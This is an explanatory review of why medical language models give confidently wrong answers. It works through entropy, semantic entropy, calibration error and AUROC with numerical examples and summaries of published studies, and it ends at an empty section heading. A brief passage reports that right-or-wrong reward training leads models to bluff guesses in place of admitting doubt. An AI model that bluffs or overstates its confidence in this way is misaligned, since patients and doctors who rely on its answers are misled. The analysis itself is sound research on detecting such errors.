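# Confident Errors in Medical Language Models: Sparse Specialist Knowledge and Misleadingly Low Entropy

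## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most medical exam questions correctly, but they give some wrong answers without any sign of doubt. One explanation for these confident errors is that facts about rare diseases and other specialist topics appear only a few times in the text the models learn from, so a model learns them badly and substitutes something more common. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. If the model puts nearly all of its probability on the substitute, the entropy is low, and a reader or a safety check may take this for certainty.

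*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes an error of roughly this kind, from a question-answering system run mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The system had to identify the microbe infecting a patient who, after a week in hospital following a stroke, developed a fever, a cough that brought up pus and a new patch of solidified lung. It sampled eight answers, and all eight named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the bacterium usually suspected in pneumonia caught outside hospital. The correct answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*. One of the eight explanations carefully ruled out tuberculosis and another bacterium, but none dealt with the week in hospital. When the researchers added documents retrieved by searches on hospital-acquired pneumonia, all eight new answers named *Staphylococcus aureus*.

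In this case, a common answer clearly displaced a less common one. It is much less clear that the model lacked the relevant knowledge, because the question contained the clue and *Staphylococcus aureus* is a well-known bacterium. The documents could have supplied new knowledge or only helped the model retrieve what it had already learned, and Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation.

The problem is sharper for rare diseases, because their early signs are often nonspecific and overlap with those of common conditions (*RareAlert*, 2026). In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) gave four models 28 case histories of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that affects several organ systems, and 28 of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a very common lung condition. From the history alone, the models put the right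 disease first in 7–36% of the rare cases and 82–89% of the common ones. With examination and laboratory results added, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 32% to 71% on the rare disease and Doubao 1.5 from 36% to 79%, so those two models must have learned a fair amount about it. Raters found 61 faults in the final diagnoses that missed the rare disease, and classed nine of them as a preference for a common disease even though the model had identified clues to the rare one. Each model saw each case only once, so the study doesn't show whether the wrong answers would recur on a second attempt.

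Naming the common disease can be good judgement. If 95 of every 100 patients with some set of symptoms have the common disease, a model is right to give it a probability of 0.95, even though naming it every time will be wrong for five of them. The explanation at issue requires the model to give the common disease a higher probability than the evidence warrants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a case in which a patient reports only a fever, which fits flu, a cold or pneumonia about equally well, and the model answers "flu" nearly every time.

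### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This is why the same question can get different answers. T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. T = 1 leaves the model's computed probabilities unchanged, and a lower T shifts probability towards the tokens that were already more probable.

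Sampling temperature affects how often repeated answers agree. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.95 to the common disease and 0.05 to the rare one. At a temperature of 0.7, the setting in the pneumonia study, the common disease's share rises to about 0.985, and it will be the answer in all eight of eight samples 89% of the time, compared with 66% at a temperature of 1. Eight identical answers are therefore quite compatible with a 0.05 probability for the rare disease. This calculation treats the diagnosis as a single token, but models usually write out some reasoning first, which can vary from sample to sample.

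### What the stages of training do

The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were correct, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out.

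Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it both to teach models to follow instructions and to add specialist knowledge. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), for example, describes RareSeek-R1, a version of the general model DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned on material about rare diseases.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule strongly affects whether the model expresses doubt. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff on exams because guessing can gain them points. According to *Large Language Model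 Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Hallucination, calibration and ranking

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. If a doctor checks 200 statements from a model and finds 12 of them false, the hallucination rate is 6%. The rate depends on the definition used. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content, so if ten more of the 200 statements were true but misleading, the rate under its definition would be 11%.

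Some hallucinations change each time the question is asked. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. An arbitrary error like this is called a confabulation. The pneumonia answer, which was the same all eight times, is a self-consistent error. The explanation examined here concerns confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats whenever it is asked or assigns a high probability.

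Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80 are right. To put a number on the mismatch, researchers sort the answers into groups (B_m) with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here n is the total number of answers. Suppose the model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right, so its accuracy there is 75% and the gap is 0.15. It gets 24 of the second group right, so its accuracy is 60% and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

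Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, measured this for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. Averaged over the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second of the six in accuracy but fifth in ECE. Underconfidence also raises the ECE, because the formula takes absolute values. A model that claims 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, so that score doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, although Boie and colleagues write that it does.

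A model can have a perfect ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. If it is right 87% of the time and reports 87% confidence on every question, its ECE is zero, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 1.5 and 0.1, and three right answers have scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.9. The 1.5 is higher than all three right answers' scores and the 0.1 is higher than only one, so the wrong answer scores higher in four of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.67.

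### Entropy

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over all possible outcomes, and H is measured in bits. For a question with four options, each with probability 0.25, every term is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and H is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If one option has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the first term is 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.043 and the others are 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.066 each, so H is about 0.24 bits.

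It makes no difference to the 0.24 which option holds the 0.97. The formula contains the probabilities and nothing about which answer is correct.

The entropy formula also works for repeated answers, with p as the share of samples that gave each answer. The eight pneumonia answers have an entropy of zero. A five-to-three split would have given 0.95 bits, and the three different birthdays give 1.58 bits. Token entropy applies the formula to the model's next-token probabilities, and semantic entropy applies it to the meanings of sampled answers, so two wordings of one diagnosis count as the same answer.

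### Four things that people call confidence

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one word for four quantities.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to each token, or piece, of its answer. These probabilities can be combined into a single number for a whole diagnosis in different ways, and the result can mislead. Ren and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the software splits into five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but the other four were highly probable once "Ant" was in place, and the average over the five was 0.754. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the first token had a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.92, the average would be 0.76, but the probability of the whole phrase (the product) would be only 0.07.

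Agreement between samples is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a study of how models that accept images read electrocardiograms, found that the most consistent model was the least accurate and the most accurate one was the least consistent.

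Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Boie and colleagues, for instance, showed each model its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models reported the same numeric confidence for patients unlike any in their training as for a textbook case.

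Estimating the real chance of being right requires checking many answers against the facts. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the eight samples in the pneumonia study agreed from the start on 746 questions. 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong, so the real chance of being right was 87% despite 100% agreement. Entropy is zero for all 746 answers, so it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones (an AUROC of exactly 0.5).

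### The claim in three links

With these terms the explanation comes apart into three statements:

1. Specialist knowledge is rare in the training text, so the model gets it wrong.
2. The wrong answer comes out confident, with most of the probability on it or the same content in every sample.
3. People or software read the low entropy as certainty and trust the answer.

*Decoding Rarity* (2025), a review of language models in rare-disease diagnosis, holds that the scarcity of rare diseases in general text can lead models to connect symptoms with the wrong conditions. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested models on single medical facts and found them especially weak on rare conditions and often overconfident when wrong. In one example, GPT-4o-mini rejected the true statement that a certain benign bile duct tumour belongs to the gastrointestinal tract. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical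 Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work, on the grounds that an answer is more trustworthy when a model's sampled answers agree.

But any one of the three can fail while the others hold. Models make many mistakes about things they know. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters sorted 928 wrong responses by cause. Missing knowledge accounted for 19% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but only 4% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The split is approximate, because the raters could judge only from what the models wrote. The stronger models mostly ignored or misread clues they had been given. Such errors can be confident too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions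 designed to defeat habitual reasoning, and each model's sampled answers agreed far more often than its accuracy justified. Inflexible reasoning is therefore a rival explanation for confident errors, and it doesn't depend on rare facts.

A model that lacks a fact also doesn't have to answer confidently. DeepSeek-V3 evidently didn't know the birthday, and its guesses varied, as one would naively expect. When a model's guesses agree on a wrong answer, something besides the missing knowledge must make them agree. One candidate is knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its context.

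Trusting low entropy is often reasonable. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the entropy of GPT-4o's answers to licensing-exam questions separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.87. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers to such questions are right about seven times in eight, so a doctor can reasonably take one as probably right but would be mistaken to treat it as settled.

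## What entropy measures and what it leaves out

Researchers compute the entropy of a model's output over single tokens, whole answers or the meanings of answers, and these can give quite different values for the same question. For example, sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that blocks G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, mention a model that, when asked "What is the target of sotorasib?", sometimes correctly named G12C and sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. Here are ten answers that such a model might give, with illustrative wordings and numbers.

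| Sampled answer | Tokens | Probability of the whole answer | Average probability per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C. | 10 | 0.064 | 0.76 |
| The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C. | 13 | 0.040 | 0.78 |
| It targets the KRAS G12C mutation. | 11 | 0.027 | 0.72 |
| Sotorasib inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS. | 14 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| Sotorasib is a KRAS G12C inhibitor. | 12 | 0.051 | 0.78 |
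| The drug's target is mutant KRAS, specifically G12C. | 16 | 0.002 | 0.68 |
| Sotorasib acts on the KRAS protein with the G12C mutation. | 17 | 0.004 | 0.72 |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D. | 10 | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12D. | 13 | 0.020 | 0.74 |
| Sotorasib targets EGFR. | 8 | 0.046 | 0.68 |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The last column is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so 0.76 raised to the tenth power gives the 0.064 in the first row.

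### Entropy over tokens and whole answers

Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token at a single step. Six of the ten answers open with "Sotorasib", three with "The" and one with "It". If the model's probabilities for these opening tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy at that point is 1.30 bits. If the model has written "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" and gives C a probability of 0.78, D 0.20 and V (another mutant) 0.02, the entropy is 0.86 bits. By this measure, the model is less certain about how to start the sentence than about which mutant the drug blocks, although the opening word makes no difference to a doctor.

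Averaging entropy over all the tokens doesn't help much, because most of them are routine and only one or two carry the medical content. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found a similar problem in model-written programs, where neither the average token entropy nor an average restricted to the top 10% of tokens reliably separated programs that worked from those that failed.

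The entropy of the whole answer is −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over every text s that the model could write. There are too many to list, so researchers sample some answers and average −log₂ P(s). For the ten above, the average is 5.6 bits. Long answers raise the average because each extra token lowers P(s). The wordy but correct "The drug's target is mutant KRAS, specifically G12C" contributes 8.9 bits, while "Sotorasib targets EGFR", which names the wrong protein, contributes 4.5.

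Length normalisation divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. The average is then 0.46 bits per token, and the wordy right answer and the EGFR answer tie at 0.56. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) write in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this division amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the correction because it has some empirical success, but admit that it has little theoretical justification.

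Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already tried whole-answer entropy at Anthropic, on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They hypothesized that a model that knows an answer will keep giving it, while a model that doesn't will make up various answers. They sampled 200 answers to each question. On trivia, the largest model's entropy was lower on average for the questions it got right. On programming tasks, entropy became a worse guide as the models grew, because the larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct programs. They concluded that answer entropy was "not a robust measure" of what a model knows, especially for more capable models.

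### Entropy over meanings

Part of that trouble comes from counting every difference in wording as a difference in answer. Kuhn and colleagues removed it by grouping answers by meaning before calculating the entropy, and called the result semantic entropy. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "KRAS G12C" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to the question about sotorasib it means the same as the full sentence. A second, smaller language model compares the answers. When Kuhn and colleagues checked its judgements against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for the other.

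The ten sotorasib answers fall into three groups, with seven answers for G12C, two for G12D and one for EGFR. The probability of a group c is the sum over its members, and semantic entropy is the ordinary formula applied to the groups:

P(c) = Σ_{s in c} P(s)

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log₂ P(c)

Adding the whole-answer probabilities gives about 0.202 for G12C, 0.048 for G12D and 0.046 for EGFR. These total only 0.30 because the model could have phrased its answer in many other ways. Dividing by the total gives shares of 0.68, 0.16 and 0.15, and a semantic entropy of 1.22 bits. With the length-normalised probabilities from the last column, the shares are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09, and the entropy is 1.13 bits. Counting answers instead of using their probabilities gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.16 bits. This version, called discrete semantic entropy, needs only the model's text, and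 Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well. Counting exact wordings instead of meanings would have given 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, because no two sentences match.

The grouping can separate answers that differ only in how specific they are. If one of the seven G12C answers had said only "Sotorasib targets KRAS", the longer answers would entail it but it wouldn't entail them. It would then form its own group and raise the discrete entropy to 1.57 bits, though nothing in it is false. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date. Medical answers often differ in precision ("pneumonia", "bacterial pneumonia"), so I expect the same problem there.

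### The *Nature* study of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, facts from Wikipedia, real Google queries, elementary-school arithmetic and the life sciences. The life-science set, BioASQ, comes from an annual biomedical question-answering challenge. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld the background passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model generated one answer per question at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 compared with the reference answer. The researchers computed the entropy from ten more answers generated at a temperature of 1.

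Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790. Length-normalised entropy, which does not group answers by meaning, reached 0.691. A method that shows the model its own sampled answers and takes the probability it gives to a proposed answer being true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687. Semantic entropy's advantage held across model families and sizes. Still, in about a fifth of pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one has the lower entropy.

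The method works well on a BioASQ question about the function of a protein called STARD10. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered that the protein inhibits the mTOR pathway, which helps control cell growth. In further samples, it answered that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, that it regulates the exchange of DNA when egg and sperm cells form, and that it promotes the breakdown of fats in the liver. The reference answer is that STARD10 transfers lipids. The model evidently had little information about the protein, and its answers varied widely.

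Despite their study's title, Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, the wrong answers that change from sample to sample. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because its training text contained them, falsehoods that it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality". They do argue that confabulations are a principal kind of error, because the classifier trained on internal activity did worse than their method even though it could in principle catch the other kinds as well. That inference is rather weak, since the classifier may just have been a poor detector and the models date from 2023.

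The sampling settings also hide some of the model's uncertainty. The researchers used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. If a model gives the first token of a common diagnosis a probability of 0.97, that token passes the threshold alone, so no other token can appear at that step, however many samples the researchers take.

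### Why entropy can't tell true from false

Swapping the labels G12C and G12D throughout the table would make the model wrong eight times in ten instead of three, but every entropy calculated above would stay the same. This holds for any distribution, including the earlier one with 0.97 on one of four options, because the entropy formula doesn't use the labels.

Low entropy indicates correctness only if the answers to which a model assigns high probability are usually true. Two models could each assign 0.97 to one option on each of 100 questions, yet one could be right 97 times and the other 60 times. Their entropies would be identical, so you would need the answer key to tell which model to trust.

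*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to expect a model's sharp beliefs to be true fairly often. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a large group, but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its pretraining loss by shifting some probability away from that meaning whenever it is 70% confident. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The paper proves only part of this argument, but its experimental results are consistent with it. In more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 50 samples per question, nearly all the models that had only been through pretraining were well calibrated over meanings when they answered directly.

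Further training to follow instructions often left the models miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. In a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on example answers barely harmed calibration, but further training to favour the better-rated of two answers made it much worse. Models were also miscalibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, though the pretrained-only models became underconfident. People who ask a chatbot medical questions are using a model that has had further training.

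Even a well-calibrated model can be overconfident about rare diseases. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 900 right. If 50 of the questions concern rare diseases and it gets 25 of those right, its accuracy is 50% on rare diseases and about 92% on the rest, but its calibration over the whole set is perfect. The argument from the pretraining penalty is weaker here, because a correction that applies only to a few rare topics would reduce the penalty very little. None of the four question sets that Nakkiran and colleagues used was medical, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

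Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, turn the point about truth into a theorem. Let p be the share of answers that are right and I the mutual information between a score and correctness, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Then:

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

If half the answers are right and I is 0.01 (using natural logarithms), the AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. Srey and colleagues then prove that I can be arbitrarily close to zero when the score is entropy. Their construction uses a right and a wrong answer that diverge at one key choice and then continue with routine tokens, much as "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" do.

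The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but experiments are needed to determine how closely real models resemble it. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, Srey and colleagues found that entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for Ministral-3-8B and 0.34 for Qwen-3-4B. A score of 0.34 is worse than guessing, so Qwen's wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than its right ones. An entropy threshold that works for one model could therefore be useless or harmful for another.

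*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the problem on trivia questions with Qwen3 4B, a similar Qwen model. Semantic entropy did well overall, with an AUROC of 0.844, but a substantial share of the questions had an entropy of about zero, and the model got some of these right and others wrong. No cut-off can separate answers with the same score. A hospital that wanted only the safest answers would be choosing from this group.

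How often a low-entropy answer is wrong also depends on the questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models can pick up from their training text. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060, but the two ranges overlapped too much for entropy to be useful. Difficulty also matters. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) divided answers at the median entropy and found that wrong answers in the lower half made up 3% of answers to school mathematics problems and 31% of answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

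### Is semantic entropy blind to ignorance?

Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that entropy can't detect missing knowledge at all. Their argument distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what is being predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that the total uncertainty about an answer's meaning is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and that semantic entropy is only the aleatoric part.

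The epistemic part reflects disagreement between models that would explain the training data about equally well. Suppose there are two such models, and on a four-option question one gives option A a probability of 0.97 and the other gives option B 0.97. Each has an entropy of 0.24 bits. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for each of the others, which has an entropy of 1.14 bits. The difference, 0.90 bits, is the epistemic part, and someone who samples only one of the models can't detect it. Measuring it properly would require training many large models, which is too expensive for almost anyone.

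*Semantic Energy* (2025) infers that semantic entropy fails to capture a model's lack of knowledge, which is too strong as a claim about practice. The scattered answers about STARD10 look very much like a lack of knowledge, and semantic entropy detected them. "Aleatoric" in the formula means randomness in the output of one fixed model, and that output will often, though not always, be more random when the model has learned a fact badly. *Semantic Energy* argues more convincingly that entropy would represent real uncertainty accurately only if the training text matched the real world and the model reproduced the distribution of that text without bias. Medical text doesn't meet the first condition if, for example, it describes rare complications more or less often than they occur.

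*Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes most current uncertainty methods as "just unsupervised clustering algorithms" that measure a model's consistency with itself. This is a fair description of the procedure, but self-consistency correlates with truth for many models and many kinds of question. The strength of that correlation in medicine must be measured.

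### High entropy on right answers

Entropy can also be high when none of the answers is wrong. A model asked to name a drug for high blood pressure might say amlodipine four times in ten, lisinopril three times, losartan twice and chlorthalidone once. All four are standard treatments. The semantic entropy is 1.85 bits, well above the 1.16 bits for the sotorasib answers, of which three in ten were wrong. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't lower the entropy, because the four drugs are different answers.

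The programs in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment raised the same difficulty. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee) points out that most later tests avoided it by using questions with a single right answer. On such questions a perfectly informed model has an entropy of zero, so any spread is a sign of ignorance. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) attributes existing methods' good results to this and tests the methods on ambiguous questions whose correct answer distributions are known. Their performance fell close to random guessing.

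In much of diagnosis, the evidence fits several conditions. For the patient in Ren and colleagues' example, who reports only a fever, a model with good medical knowledge should spread its answers evenly over flu, a cold and pneumonia, which gives an entropy of about 1.58 bits. A model that always answers "flu" has an entropy of zero but is worse. A safety check that passes low-entropy answers and stops high-entropy ones would therefore favor the worse model.

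### Confident nonsense, refusals and citations

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, defend token entropy as a warning signal and also describe where it fails. They put 200 questions to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had answers anyone could look up, and half had none because they were about future events or about people, diseases and publications that don't exist. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36, which means the models tended to claim more confidence when they were making things up.

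Mason and Anand estimated how much entropy would help a checker who could review a fixed share of the answers and replace any fabrication with a refusal. Without checks, the models handled 75.8% of the questions correctly. Checking the 30% of answers with the most suspicious entropy raised this to 90.2%. Choosing the answers by length instead, on the theory that fabrications are wordier, raised it to 87.6%, so length gave most of the improvement that entropy did.

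The same computation produces a model's token and its confidence, and it can put 0.97 on a wrong token as easily as on a right one. Mason and Anand argue that entropy is hard to fake because this shared computation prevents standard training from teaching a model to combine a sharp distribution with wrong tokens. Their conclusion doesn't follow, and they concede in their limitations section that models produce confident, low-entropy nonsense.

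A second weakness of entropy is that it can't distinguish an honest refusal from a confident correct answer, because a model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions writes "I don't know" with very low entropy. This seems less serious than Mason and Anand suggest, since a reader can recognize a refusal, but software that uses only the entropy score can't. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on short biographies, they handled refusals by setting the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the sampled answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

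Entropy tends to be lower for invented citations than for real ones. A model can invent a reference by following the familiar pattern of surname, "et al." and year, but a real reference requires particular names and a particular date, which the model predicts with less certainty. Using entropy to decide which references in a medical answer to check would therefore tend to put the real ones first. Mason and Anand instead look up whether the cited work exists. Using this lookup for citations and entropy for everything else raised the result from 90.2% to 91.8% when they could check 30% of the answers, but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% when they could check only 10%.

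## Experiments that found confident errors

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often language models make low-entropy errors. Most used trivia or school science questions, because a program can check short factual answers.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes on TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and SciQ, which contains school science questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers agreed and inconsistent otherwise.

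Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model is right 80% of the time instead of 60%, but half of its errors are self-consistent, compared with a quarter of the small model's. A safety check that looks for disagreement between samples would catch a smaller share of the larger model's errors.

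On SciQ, semantic entropy separated Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

The AUROC of 0.46 follows largely from the definition. When all 15 samples agree, their discrete semantic entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. A right answer whose samples also agree ties with the error and counts half, while a right answer with any spread ranks as more suspect than the error and counts zero. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so 0.46 would correspond to a share of 92%. Two other findings are more informative than this score. These errors don't become rarer in larger models, and other kinds of detector also had difficulty identifying them. Tan and colleagues got better results by adding evidence from a second model's internal activity.

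The low sampling temperature probably increased the number of self-consistent errors. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would produce the wrong answer in all 15 samples 83% of the time.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model could repeat an error because it never learned the fact, learned a falsehood, or failed to use something it knew. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied only the last of these. They first asked each question plainly, after three worked examples, and collected six answers: one from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and five from sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six matched the reference exactly.

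The researchers then asked the same questions again, adding a short introduction to each. In the "Child" setting, the introduction is a request for help with a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, it describes two students taking a hard test that they only need to pass. The weaker student answers, and the text encourages guessing and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither introduction has anything to do with the answer. With the Child introduction, Mistral-7B got 691 TriviaQA questions wrong and 18,916 right, an error rate of 3.5% on questions that it had just answered correctly six times. The true rate may be a little higher, because the researchers discarded many apparent errors that could have been correct answers worded differently.

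To measure certainty, they used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold t that minimised this sum:

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

They calculated the threshold on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural proportions, about 27 right answers to each wrong one for Mistral, the best threshold is lower, because misclassifying even a small share of the right answers adds a lot to the total number of misclassified answers. A lower threshold would count more of the errors as certain, so the balanced version is the more cautious choice.

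Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. For Mistral with the Child introduction, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. These were roughly 140 answers, or 0.7% of the questions that Mistral could demonstrably answer correctly.

A probability of 0.5 is a weak standard for certainty, but about 20% of the errors made by the instruction-tuned version of Mistral had a probability of 0.9 or more. This version also made more errors, 1,338 against 16,512 right answers, so these very confident errors amount to about 1.5% of the questions it knew the answers to. The Llama and Gemma models showed a similar shift after instruction tuning. Gemma-2-27B gave its wrong answers with the same certainty as the smaller Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more.

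The errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-probability errors that the instruction-tuned Mistral made on TriviaQA in the Child setting with those it made in the Alice-Bob setting. Of all the questions in either group, 36% were in both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size.

The published examples vary in quality. In a clear case, the instruction-tuned Llama could identify hydrogen chloride as the gas that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, but answered "hydrogen gas" after the Child introduction, with a probability of 0.98. Gemma's answer "species richness" counted as an error because the reference answer for the number of different species in an area was "biodiversity", although species richness is the standard term. The instruction-tuned Gemma named Molly Parker as the mother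 in *Lost in Space*, which is correct for the 2018 remake. Three of the six examples have probabilities between 0.31 and 0.49, which few people would call certain. Some of the errors are clearly both real and confident, but the 10–40% range probably overstates how many.

### Knowledge and certainty

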